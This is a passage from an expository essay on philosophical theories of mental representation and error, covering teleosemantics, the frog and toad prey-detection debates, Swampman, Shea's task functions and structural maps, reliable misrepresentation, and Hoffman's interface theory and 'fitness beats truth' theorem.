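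The direction of movement mattered as well as shape. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) report Ewert's finding that toads tried to feed more often when an elongated object moved along its own length, as a worm does. The same object was much less attractive when it moved at right angles to its length, a stimulus sometimes called an "antiworm". Movement also matters to frogs, which ignore a dead fly in front of them but turn towards a moving one, snap it up and wipe their mouths.

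A class of cells in the toad's brain, called T5-2, is a good candidate for the vehicle. Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, summarises the evidence, which Neander discussed at length. T5-2 cells are in the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain. They respond selectively to worm-like movement in a particular part of the visual field, and their activity makes the toad turn towards that place. Their responses match the toad's behaviour, unlike those of the three kinds of cell that carry signals from the retina.

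The most familiar dispute in teleosemantics is over what such a state represents. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state means *food*, because only food enabled the prey-catching system to perform its function of feeding the frog.

Neander looked instead at what the producer responds to. Selection can favour a visual system for a response only if the system actually has that response. A frog's eyes and brain react to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, so the state means *small, dark, moving thing*. On her account, the equivalent state in toads means *moving worm-like thing*. To avoid concluding that the state represents the image on the retina, Neander added that selection favoured the visual system for responding to the image as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

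Other philosophers have proposed different contents. Manolo Martínez favours something like *fly*, meaning the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value so often occur together. Nicholas Agar combines the properties into *small, dark, moving food*. The proposals disagree about which of the frog's responses are errors:

| Proposed content | Moving lead pellet | Small, dark, edible beetle | Experimenter's hand |
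|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | Accurate | Accurate | Error |
| Food (Millikan) | Error | Accurate | Error |
| Fly (Martínez) | Error | Error | Error |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | Error | Accurate | Error |

The case in the last column occurs in real animals. Frogs with damage to a region called the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own limbs. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, a paper on zebrafish, cites similar results in toads. After damage to the thalamus and a neighbouring region, toads try to catch large objects they would normally avoid. Neander's theory therefore still allows for misrepresentation, even though it implies that a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no visual error.

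Where the error lies also depends on what the signal means. Dennett notes that if the signal from a frog's eye means that a fly is approaching, the eye has passed on false information about the pellet. If the signal means only that there is a dark moving patch on the retina, the signal is accurate and the fault lies in later processing.

Toads can also stop responding to things that repeatedly turn out not to be prey. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that this habituation may keep toads from approaching windblown leaves again and again. On Millikan's theory, a toad that ignores the leaf has stopped making a mistake, whereas on Neander's, its visual system may represent a worm-like movement accurately both before and after habituation, and only its behaviour changes.

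Egan thinks the T5-2 evidence settles the dispute in Neander's favour, because these cells do not respond to food that doesn't look like a moving worm. The evidence shows what sets the cells off, but Millikan can accept all of it because she holds that what causes a representation may differ from what it represents. The choice between them depends partly on whether one wants to explain how the toad's visual system works, which suits Neander's account of content, or why catching the objects that set off these cells kept toads alive, which suits Millikan's.

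### Whether functions fix a single content

Fodor objects that evolution cannot determine whether the frog's internal state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in the frog's natural surroundings, all flies are small, dark, moving things and all such things are flies. Then snapping at either benefits the frog equally, and a biologist could describe the function either way. If the content depends on which description the biologist chooses, it is not a fact about the frog.

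The usual reply is that two properties can always occur together while only one of them explains selection. Hearts always thump when they pump, for example, but they were selected for pumping. This answers Fodor's general claim but leaves a difficulty in the frog's case, where several properties contributed to selection and none was a side effect. Detecting something small, dark and moving helped the frog to catch it, which fed the frog and so helped it to reproduce.

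Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire only when a small target moves in the right direction, and the flight they trigger ends in a catch about 95 per cent of the time. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* distinguishes two problems in determining what such neurons represent. *Horizontal* indeterminacy, or the distality problem, concerns whether they represent the mosquito or the light it reflects onto the dragonfly's eye. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns which of the target's properties they represent, such as being a mosquito, being small or being nutritious. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem, because the dragonfly's motor system needs a mosquito and not a pattern of light. But it does not solve the vertical problem, because the mosquito's size, food value and lack of poison all helped to explain past success.

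The same feature of Millikan's theory could also make contents too specific. An infected fly, or a crow standing nearby, can be fatal to a feeding frog. Past snaps therefore helped only when the food was uninfected and no crow was nearby, so the state might seem to represent all of these conditions. Millikan replies that a producer could have the function of matching such a specific condition only if it were sensitive to signs of it, and the frog's visual system is not sensitive to infections. The reply is reasonable, but it makes content depend again on the producer's abilities, which were Neander's starting point.

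A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski makes the disagreement clearer. A mutation gives some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, a brain state, B, that occurs when they see red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, B means *red*, which better explains why the kimu would approach the flag.

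Dennett concludes that where the evidence supports more than one description of a function equally well, there is no fact about which is correct. One of his examples is that many animals, from fish to humans, are especially sensitive to patterns with vertical symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature, almost the only things with such patterns were other animals facing the viewer. An internal state that responds to these patterns could therefore mean *vertical symmetry* or *something is looking at me*, and Dennett thinks no principle settles which.

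A state can be wrong even when its content is indeterminate in this way. Every content proposed for the frog excludes the experimenter's hand, so a frog that snaps at the hand is wrong whichever content is correct. The philosopher Karl Bergman compares the remaining indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs. Some questions, such as whether a healthy frog is wrong about a pellet, may have no answer until we specify which state we mean and which use of it. That is a limitation for a theory meant to say exactly what each state represents, but much less of one for a theory meant to explain how states can be wrong at all.

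### A duplicate without a history

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical duplicate of him, now known as Swampman. Davidson's friends and family would notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on a selected-effect theory his parts have no functions and his states can be neither true nor false. So if he swerved to avoid a piece of paper that looked like a cat, he would not have misperceived it, which many people find very hard to believe.

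Dretske answered with a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Dretske sees no basis for saying that the gauge fails, because nobody designed it to do anything. People would still be tempted to call it broken. If that intuition is wrong, their intuitions about Swampman may be wrong too.

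The comparison is weaker for minds than for cars. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like content. Dretske would deny that Swampman has sensations at all, and Neander and Papineau hold that a being can be conscious without having states that represent anything, but both positions are hard to accept.

Another reply is that teleosemantics concerns the real nature of representation, which intuition may not reveal. In 1700 people could imagine water without H₂O, though it was impossible. Similarly, a Swampman with true and false beliefs might be imaginable but impossible. Papineau concedes that Swampman might have beliefs, but holds that teleosemantics describes only what representation is in the actual world. The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that this abandons the aim of reducing content to functions.

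Bence Nanay defines function without appealing to a history of selection. On his theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's states could have content from the moment he appeared. Critics have attacked this account heavily, and history is also useful for classifying organs. If biologists classified kidneys by their present powers alone, they would count Swampman's as kidneys but exclude the failed kidneys of people on dialysis. Denying content to Swampman is a real drawback of the historical account, but it follows from the feature that lets a damaged organ keep a function it cannot perform.

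### Malfunction without falsehood

In teleosemantics, a state misrepresents when its function is to correspond to some condition and that condition does not hold. This differs from malfunction. A heart that stops has malfunctioned without misrepresenting anything, because hearts have no function of this kind. A relay that trips at the wrong moment has also malfunctioned without misrepresenting. Misrepresentation can also occur when nothing is broken, as when a healthy monkey mistakes rustling grass for a leopard.

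Even a system that represents things can fail without representing anything falsely. Millikan (1991) notes in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics* that a theory must account for both representations that are not true and states that are not representations at all. Egan illustrates the difference with an adding machine whose physical states stand for numbers. Given 57 and 43, the machine adds correctly if it goes into the state for 100 and makes a mistake if it goes into the state for 99. If severe damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned without giving a wrong answer.

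Egan also concludes that none of this depends on history, because the mathematical function and the mapping from physical states to numbers are enough to separate correct answers, mistakes and breakdowns. She argues that computational theories of vision and movement work in the same way, without mentioning what evolution selected. This is a persuasive description of scientific practice, but a different mapping could assign 100 to the state that now stands for 99, and the machine's mistake would become a correct answer. Something must make one mapping the right one. For a brain, on Egan's account, theorists begin with a task at which the system succeeds, such as grasping a nearby object, and look for a computation that explains the success. This approach starts from success instead of selection, but it still requires an account of what counts as success for the system itself.

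## Error as failed action, failed prediction or a mismatched map

Like Egan, Shea starts from behaviour that succeeds, but he also tries to explain what makes it a success for the system itself. In his view, accurate representation should explain why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. A theorist therefore has to identify success before determining what any state represents.

### What counts as success

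Shea calls the outcomes that count as successes *task functions*. The system must produce such an outcome robustly, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. The outcome must also have helped to preserve the behaviour that leads to it, through natural selection, through learning from feedback or by keeping an individual organism alive. Deliberate design can replace this history, but any resulting content is then derived.

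An *E. coli* bacterium swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and heads off in a random direction, which usually takes it out of danger. Because this behaviour has helped to keep that bacterium alive, reaching safety is one of its task functions, whatever tumbling did for its ancestors. When a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, producing the smile is also a task function, though evolution did not select it.

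Shea's simplest illustration is a machine that moves along a line towards a power source. An internal register, r, tracks its position. The machine subtracts r from another stored value, t, to get the remaining distance, which sets the speed of its wheels. If the source is 10 metres along the line, t is 10 and the machine starts at 4 metres, it has 6 metres to go and stops when r reaches 10. At first, t varied at random, and it settled at 10 only because the machine happened to recharge there. Reaching the source is therefore a task function the machine acquired by learning.

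Now suppose noise adds 2 to r. The machine stops when r reads 10, but it has travelled only 8 metres, and its battery runs down. It failed because r misrepresented its position. If an earthquake had assembled the machine by chance a moment earlier, neither 8 nor 10 metres would yet be the right place to stop. Once the machine had recharged at 10 metres and kept its setting as a result, stopping at 8 metres would be an error. A newly formed Swampman's internal states have no content on this theory either, but they soon acquire some as he interacts with the world.

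The register may also correlate with other things, such as brightness if there is a lamp over the source. Shea counts only the correlations that explain success directly. Brightness helps to explain how the machine reaches power only because it correlates with position, so r represents position. As a rough test, he asks which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger. This improves on the statistical theories that had trouble with the field gate example, because hours of staring at an empty field change the frequencies but not which correlation explains what the watcher's state has helped them to do.

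Robustness matters because it gives representational content something to explain. When a rifle's trigger is pulled, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. Calling the pin's movement a representation of the trigger adds nothing to that causal explanation. But the machine reaches the same place from many starting positions, and only a description that mentions the source shows what those journeys have in common.

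### A map with one landmark out of place

The register represents position by correlating with it. Other representations depend on relations between their parts, and a map is the clearest example.

A road runs east from a village station. It passes a church after 400 metres and an inn after 700. One path leads north from the church to a mill 300 metres away, and another leads north from the inn to a field. A mapmaker draws the village at a scale of 1 centimetre to 100 metres but puts the mill at the end of the wrong path, 3 centimetres above the inn.

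| Places | Distance on the map | Distance it stands for | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station and church | 4.0 cm | 400 m | 400 m |
| Station and inn | 7.0 cm | 700 m | 700 m |
| Church and inn | 3.0 cm | 300 m | 300 m |
| Station and mill | 7.6 cm | 760 m | 500 m |
| Church and mill | 4.2 cm | 420 m | 300 m |
| Inn and mill | 3.0 cm | 300 m | 420 m |

A visitor using the map to look for the mill walks past the church, turns left at the inn and ends up in a field. The map has the mill in the wrong place, so all three distances that involve the mill are wrong, but the other three are still correct.

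The map is a *structural representation*, because a relation between its marks (how far apart they are on the paper) stands for a relation between the places. Cummins bases his theory of content on such structure. According to Millikan's (2021) *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, his theory holds that a representation represents everything that shares its structure, and does so equally. The mapmaker's sheet is therefore a perfect map of any village whose mill stands behind the inn, and it is in error only because its target is this village.

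Cummins also describes a toy car that steers by a slot cut in a card. As the car rolls forward, a pin moves along the slot and turns the wheels. The car does not detect the walls, yet it gets through a maze whose bends match the slot. In a different maze, the same card would steer it into a wall.

Since a map can be partly right, *More about Error* replaces the choice between correct and incorrect with degrees of accuracy. The size of an inaccuracy does not determine how much harm it does. The misplaced mill does not affect a visitor walking from the station to the inn, while a very small error about a mushroom can be fatal. A map that distorts some features may even be more useful than an accurate one that would be unreadable on an atlas page. Cummins concludes that accuracy cannot consist in effectiveness. Shea's theory is compatible with this distinction because it holds that past successes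 fix what a structure represents, so the structure can later be inaccurate without causing harm.

### Similarity is easy to find

Shared structure is a problematic basis for content because almost anything shares some structure with almost anything else. For example, we can pair each of four pebbles on a beach with one of the four places in the village. We can then define a relation that holds between two pebbles whenever their paired places are less than 450 metres apart. The pebbles match the village in this respect, wherever they lie. Shea notes that the same method works for any relation between things in the world.

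Even with a target chosen, something has to make one reading the right one, as with the adding machine. Millikan argues that a given structure could represent any chess position, on a suitable reading. Similarly, the map would be correct if the mark for the mill stood for a barn in the field behind the inn.

Millikan answers that the correct reading is the one that the representation's user acquired through selection or learning. She finds it peculiar that Cummins leaves this out. On his account, a representation could be correct even when its structure is upside down from the user's point of view and the system trying to use it breaks down as a result.

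Shea imposes a similar restriction. A match between two structures contributes to content only if later processing responds systematically to the relation inside the system and the corresponding relation in the world matters for a task function. The system must also exploit the match, so that the match helps explain how the system performs the task. He notes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns and rivers of India. The colonial Survey of India was still a great achievement because it produced maps on which a relation people can easily see corresponded to distances the government cared about.

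Artiga (2024) explains in *Understanding Structural Representations* that the case for structural representations in the brain rests on an analogy with maps. People find their way by exploiting the match between a map and the ground. If the brain exploits a similar match, the mechanism that provides it should count as a representation too.

This restriction excludes some obvious candidates. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, which live at different heights, from highest to lowest, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and never use a relation between calls. Similar honeybee dances correspond to similar directions, but a bee deciding where to fly does not compare one dance with another. Shea holds that each dance represents a direction, but he does not count the relation between dances as representing anything.

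*Representation and unexploited content* objects to theories that tie content to use in this way, particularly teleosemantics. It argues that a representation can have content that the system cannot yet exploit, and that any theory fit for cognitive science has to allow for this. *More about Error* describes what seems to be such a case. Galileo drew figures in which one dimension stood for time and another for velocity, so the area stood for the distance a body had travelled. When acceleration varies, one edge of the figure is curved. The area still represented the distance, even though the geometry of his day had no way of comparing it with other areas.

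Shea recognises matches that a system could come to exploit, but he does not think they provide content until processing responds to them. Galileo's figures are weak evidence against him, because Galileo decided what the areas stood for. If nobody has decided what a relation between brain cells stands for, and the brain does not use that relation, it is hard to see why it should represent one thing rather than the countless others it matches.

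### Routes in the rat's brain

Shea's main example of exploited structure comes from *place cells*, the cells in the rat's hippocampus that represent its location. One may fire when the rat is in the top-right corner of an enclosure, and another when it is halfway down the left-hand side. This alone does not make the cells a map, because it does not involve using any relation between them. The cells are not even arranged in the brain as the places are in the enclosure.

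The evidence for a map comes mostly from times when the rat is resting, asleep or about to set off. The cells then fire in sequences that its current position does not cause, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Some sequences repeat routes the rat has taken before. Others trace a route it is about to take, towards a place where it has found food or seen someone put food. Shea supposes that the rat compares possible sequences and follows the shortest. If so, it uses the match between which places are close together and which cells activate one another. The experiments he cites support the sequences and their link to later movement. The comparison remains his supposition, although several computer models show how a network of cells could find a short route.

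On this account, a rat could make an error even if every cell fired in the right place. Suppose a rat has two routes to food, one 2 metres long and the other 3. If the cells for two distant points on the longer route have become too strongly linked, the firing sequence will jump between them and finish early, and the rat will choose the longer route. A researcher who compared each cell's firing with the rat's position as it walked would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the represented distance between the two points. Conversely, a cell that fires while the rat is asleep somewhere else need not be in error, since the rat is not then using the cell to tell where it is.

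No real map of this kind is exact, and Shea doesn't require it to be. The timing of the cells could correspond to distance on many slightly different scales. He looks for the scale on which the map's degree of accuracy best explains how often the rat succeeded in the past, and accepts that several scales may explain this equally well. In that case, a discrepancy of a few millimetres may be neither definitely an error nor definitely correct.

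Similar evidence exists for people and for spaces that are not physical. In a 2016 experiment that Shea describes, people learned about cartoon birds whose legs and necks varied in length, and then had to change one bird into another. Differences between patterns of brain activity matched differences between the birds in both leg and neck length. A closer match with leg length alone would have helped people less at this task than a closer match with both lengths, so by Shea's test the activity represents both.

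### Errors that the system can detect

The rat may never find out that it took the longer route. For some theorists, a mismatch is not a misrepresentation unless the system itself can detect it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, argue that the evolutionary history of a frog's fly detector lies outside the frog, so it cannot play a causal role in what the frog does now. They follow the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who holds that whatever defines a representation's content must be internal to the system, so that the system can evaluate its own use of the representation. On this view, a state means *snake* and not *rope* because someone who mistakes a rope for a snake can, at least in principle, recognise the mistake later.

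On this proposal, to represent something is to infer that a thing with hidden properties is present. A person who sees white grains and takes them for salt expects them to taste salty. If they don't, the expectation has failed and the person should drop the inference. The same applies if the grains do something that salt should not, such as growing mould.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya simulated a small neural circuit that works this way. Its "salt" unit becomes active when the units for "looking" and "white" are active together. If "tasting" is then active but "salty" is not, an error unit responds to the missing property. Another kind of error unit responds to properties that are present but unexpected. The error units together inhibit the salt unit.

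By this standard, many artificial networks represent less than researchers say they do. An image classifier that has learned to respond to wrinkles may label a young face with painted wrinkles "old". Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that this is not a mistake from the network's own perspective, because the wrinkles are there and the network makes no further predictions about the face that could fail.

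In 2022, the philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed a related theory that bases content on an animal's ability to detect failed predictions and use them to represent the same thing more successfully in future. On a view like this, a young child who takes a fox for a dog is wrong if the child's own later corrections would exclude foxes.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also claim that only an outside observer could know the history on which teleosemantics depends, and that this observer would need representations too, which leads to a regress. Shea replies that nobody has to interpret a representation for it to have content. Past successes explain why a mechanism exists in its present form whether or not anyone knows about them, just as they explain why animals have hearts.

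A bigger problem for these theories is whether they can allow for errors that the system cannot detect. Someone who never tastes the white grains has still made a mistake that tasting would have revealed. But if a salt substitute passed every test the person could carry out, none of their expectations would fail. On these theories there would then be no error, and the state would mean *salt or perfect substitute*, which is the disjunction problem again. A defender could include tests that the person might learn in future, perhaps from a chemist, but there is no clear limit to what someone might learn. Shea makes a similar complaint about theories that define functions by their future benefits, because almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances.

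Error detection can also go wrong. A person with a heavy cold may barely taste real salt and so reject the correct inference that it is salt. A failed expectation shows that two states conflict, but determining which is mistaken requires some further standard.

Cummins and Shea can both account for errors that a system cannot detect. A map can put a mill in the wrong place even if nobody ever visits the village, and the machine with the flat battery could be in error even though it had no means of checking its register. Detection therefore seems better suited to explaining how some systems correct their errors than to defining error. Still, a person who can find out about the salt differs in an important way from a classifier that cannot find out about the paint.

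### Content as an explanatory gloss

On all these theories, a state's content is a fact about the system. Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the sciences of the mind need much less. She separates a state's *mathematical content*, such as the number or vector it stands for in a computation, from its *cognitive content*. The cognitive content is what theorists take the state to represent in the world when they explain an ability such as seeing or reaching.

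Shadmehr and Wise theorize that the brain plans a reach by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. With the hand at (30, 10) and a cup at (45, 30), in centimetres, the difference is (15, 20), so the hand should move 15 centimetres to the right and 20 forward. If the brain wrongly places the hand at (35, 10), the difference is (10, 20), and the hand ends up 5 centimetres to the left of the cup. The subtraction is correct both times, and the second result is an error only in relation to the task of grasping the cup.

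Egan's example is a visual mechanism that helps find the edges of objects. In low light it may respond to a shadow as it does to an edge. Theorists then say that it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, even though it has computed the same mathematical function as always.

Egan then imagines a duplicate of such a mechanism on a planet where light behaves differently. There its states track shadows instead of edges, and this helps its owner to see. A theorist describing both planets might say that the two mechanisms represent "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The response to a shadow on Earth would then no longer be a mistake, although the mechanism and its mathematics are the same. Egan concludes that cognitive content belongs to an "intentional gloss", which theorists add to connect a computation with the ability they set out to explain. They choose the content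 partly to make the explanation easy to follow.

A realist can reply, as Shea does, that which correlations helped to stabilise a behaviour is a causal question. He holds that the answer does not depend on anyone's interests, even if the decision to look for representational explanations does. The mechanism on Earth has helped its owner by tracking edges, and its duplicate has helped by tracking shadows, so they differ in content whatever a textbook calls them. Shea adds that if particular internal states really carry content, an error in one should produce errors in later states, as the misplaced hand produced the wrong movement.

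Egan can accept most of this. A theorist can predict from the computation itself how an error will spread, and she agrees that a state has cognitive content only if the system uses it in the right way. The remaining dispute is whether the facts about use and history determine a single task or leave theorists to choose one. The machine with the flat battery has failed no matter what a theorist wants to explain. An edge detector is harder to judge because it contributes to many of the things an animal does. A theorist who says that it misrepresented the shadow may already have chosen one of these as its task.

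## Whether a useful state can be wrong every time

The errors described so far are exceptions. The walker usually recognises cats and the edge detector usually finds edges, so a theorist can use the successes to determine what the state represents and count the rest as errors. That method fails if a state is useful but wrong every time. Colour experience may be an example. A ripe tomato reflects some wavelengths of light more than others, but some philosophers think that nothing has the redness people see in the tomato. If they are right, everyone with colour vision has always made the same mistake about tomatoes.

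### Reliable but not valid

Mendelovici compares such states to a test that is reliable but not valid. A test is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and *reliable* if it gives much the same result each time. Critics of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, say that it predicts success at college poorly, although students who retake it get similar scores. If so, the SAT is reliable but not valid, because it consistently measures something other than likely success at college, perhaps hours of preparation or parents' income.

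By her definition, an organism's state reliably misrepresents a property if three conditions hold:

1. The organism uses the state to represent objects as having the property.
2. Most or all of those objects lack it.
3. The organism makes, or would make, the same error whenever circumstances of the same type recur.

If tomatoes are not red, colour experience meets all three conditions. It represents redness but tracks how a surface reflects light. A hallucination is different because it has no regular trigger in the world. Ordinary illusions recur, but they involve representations that are accurate in most of their uses.

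A state that is always wrong could still be useful. Someone who sees their car as red can find it in a car park by looking for red. This works even if the car isn't really red, as long as it looks the same each time. People might also be wrong to think that sugar has a quality of sweetness and that many poisons have a quality of bitterness. As long as sugar and the poisons taste different, people will eat the sugar and spit out the poisons.

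### The argument against tracking theories

Every tracking theory specifies conditions that fix a state's content and holds that the state represents whatever it tracks in those conditions, so the state cannot be wrong in them. The state also succeeds in some other way in those conditions, for example by being useful. But a state that is always wrong can succeed in these ways too, because consistency is often enough for success. Mendelovici concludes that a tracking theory will count such a state as an accurate representation of whatever it tracks.

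On an *optimal-functioning* theory, a state represents what it tracks when it helps the person who now has it to survive or flourish. Seeing the car as red helps the perceiver, and the state then tracks a way of reflecting light. On this theory, the state therefore represents that way of reflecting light, and the perceiver has made no error. A theorist who wanted to maintain that colour vision is always wrong would have to claim that seeing colours never helps anyone.

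On teleological theories, a state's content depends instead on how it helped the organism's ancestors, so a state can become wrong every time if the world changes. Suppose that objects once had colours, that seeing them helped our ancestors, and that the colours have since disappeared. Our colour experiences would now always be wrong. But they would still be useful because they track reflected light, so selection would eventually make reflected light their content, and our descendants' experiences would be right. If colour experience really is mistaken, the error presumably did not begin with such a change and will not be corrected by selection.

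On Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence, a state means *red* only if nothing else would set it off unless red things did. If nothing is red, red things never set it off, but surfaces that reflect light in certain ways still do, so the state would not mean *red*. Fodor could reply that a law can hold without having any instances. Perhaps redness would set off the state if it existed, and reflected light does so only because of that law. Mendelovici finds this contrived, because the link between reflected light and colour experience is very strong and there is no independent reason to think it depends on a link with redness. A visual system that evolved to respond to reflected light might not respond to redness even if some object had it.

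Tracking theories can therefore allow for some reliable misrepresentation, but not for what she calls *clean cases*, in which the state is useful, stable over generations and firmly connected to its cause. She argues that a theory of content should leave room for clean cases because they might explain some patterns of behaviour. People can recognise a dictionary in a dark room by its weight, but they may wrongly infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps they experience heaviness as a property of the book alone, although the experience tracks a relation between the book and the earth. She also argues that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist. Someone could conclude that some things are red from the fact that they have useful experiences of redness, without examining the surfaces of any objects.

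### What each side must accept

Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2013), agrees that teleosemantics excludes clean cases of reliable misrepresentation but does not think this is a problem. He points out that the theory still allows a great deal of error. Cockroaches flee when hairs on their abdomen detect a sudden movement of air, and most of these alarms are probably false. A toad that grows up in a laboratory and sees only food pellets may misrepresent them all its life. Teleosemantics excludes only the case in which a state represents one property and a different property explains why selection preserved the state. Since the theory says these are the same property, Artiga calls this result "just a different way of stating the theory".

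He also defends the inference from representation to reality. Some researchers doubt that humans have an innate fear of spiders, because only 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds are poisonous. In his view, they assume that an innate detector of poisonous spiders could have evolved only if there were enough poisonous spiders. If scientists found that colour experience had never tracked anything, a teleosemanticist could conclude that it was not a representation, and so was not false.

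In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) accepts his point about false alarms and changes "most or all" to "all" in her second condition. She answers his main reply with a parody, the "I'm Psychic Theory", on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. The theory implies that whatever the person imagines is true, and saying that this merely restates the theory would not defend it. On spiders, she replies that selection requires a fear to be useful, not accurate. She also argues that if colour experiences represented nothing, and concepts of colour got their content by tracking, nobody could think that there are no colours.

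The underlying disagreement is about how people know what their states represent. Artiga thinks science has to settle what a state represents and introspection may get it wrong. Mendelovici thinks introspection, inference and behaviour provide evidence that does not depend on any theory of content. Tracking theorists seem to rely on such evidence too, since the disjunction problem is a problem only if they already know that a thought about horses is not a thought about horses-or-cows.

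This is a good reply to Artiga, but it does not establish that colour experience is a clear case of a useful state that is always wrong. People may learn from introspection that they represent redness without learning whether redness is a simple quality or a way of reflecting light. If it is a way of reflecting light, tomatoes are red and the experience is correct. Her example of heaviness is more persuasive because the mistaken inference about the moon is some evidence of what the experience represents.

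Artiga must accept that people could be wrong to think their colour experiences represent anything. Mendelovici must accept that some content comes from a source other than tracking, and these two papers do not identify that source. They also offer no argument that any actual state is a clear case of a useful state that is wrong every time.

Shea considers an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. An animal represents a predator 30 feet away as being only 20 feet away, so it runs faster and is more likely to survive. If the state only ever controls running, and that speed is best for predators at 30 feet, then Shea's theory implies that the state means *30 feet* and is accurate. It could mean *20 feet* only if something else fixed its content. For example, the animal might also use the state to aim stones, which would land 10 feet short. Shea doubts that the simple unconscious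 systems he discusses have such conflicting uses. His theory does allow for frequent false alarms. He leaves open whether conscious states get their content in another way, so his answer does not settle the case of colour.

Inaccuracy may be useful in humans too. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, cites work by Adrienne Prettyman on systematic errors in human spatial vision that help people tell things apart.

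### The interface theory of perception

The psychologist Donald Hoffman thinks perception is normally wrong in systematic ways. According to his *interface theory*, natural selection shaped perception to guide useful behaviour, not to describe the world, so even space and time may belong only to our way of perceiving. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored far apart on the hard drive, but a desktop that showed their true locations would be much less useful. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that fitness and truth are distinct because the fitness an animal gains depends on the animal, its state and its action as well as on the world.

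*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Fresh pools and very salty pools would look different to a frog with accurate perception, but the same to a frog with an interface, because both are equally bad for its eggs.

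The second frog may not be wrong about anything. If its percept means *bad for eggs*, the percept is accurate, and a teleosemanticist could well assign it that content. The frog is wrong only if its percept represents some other property that the pools lack. Hoffman's conclusion that perception is mostly false therefore requires a claim about what percepts represent, and facts about fitness alone don't establish that claim.

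### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017), which Hoffman co-wrote, compares two strategies in a mathematical model of animals competing for territories. Each territory produces a percept that could come from several states of the world. An animal using the *truth* strategy works out the most probable state behind each percept, then chooses the percept for which that state offers the most fitness. An animal using the *fitness-only* strategy averages fitness over all the possible states behind each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

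Their example has three foods and two signals:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Given signal 1, the probabilities of foods A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given signal 2, they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The truth strategy assumes each signal comes from its most probable food, so it treats signal 1 as B and signal 2 as C. It prefers signal 1 because B has a fitness value of 4 and C has a value of 3. But the average fitness is 5 for signal 1 and 6.6 for signal 2, which more often comes from the most valuable food, A. The fitness-only strategy chooses signal 2, and animals that use it would eventually replace the others.

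The theorem generalises this result. Over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, it gives a lower bound of (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1) on the chance that fitness-only strictly dominates, where *n* is the number of percepts. The bound is 1/3 for four percepts and 0.98 for 101.

Much of the proof follows from the definitions. The fitness-only strategy selects the percept with the highest average fitness, so the truth strategy cannot select a better one. Fitness-only does strictly better whenever the two strategies select different percepts, and the formula estimates how often that happens. This estimate is doubtful because it treats all pairs of choices as equally likely, even though both strategies use the same fitness values. If each percept could come from only one state of the world, the strategies would always make the same choice, however many percepts there were.

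A deeper problem is that the fitness-only animal needs accurate probabilities for all three foods, whereas the truth strategy ignores all but the most probable one. The example therefore shows that it is better to act on everything one knows than on a single best guess. The winning strategy in Prakash and colleagues' model depends on inference about the objective world, even though they conclude that perception is not such an inference. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the theorem circular because it implies that evolution favours whatever improves fitness but does not explain how an animal could find the features that matter.

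### Animals with more than one task

Hoffman's case also rests on simulations of evolving populations of artificial agents. These simulations typically assume that fitness peaks at an intermediate amount of a resource, as with water, since an animal can die of thirst or drown. If fitness always rose with the amount, an interface tuned to fitness would still rank amounts in their true order. The agents also had only one task.

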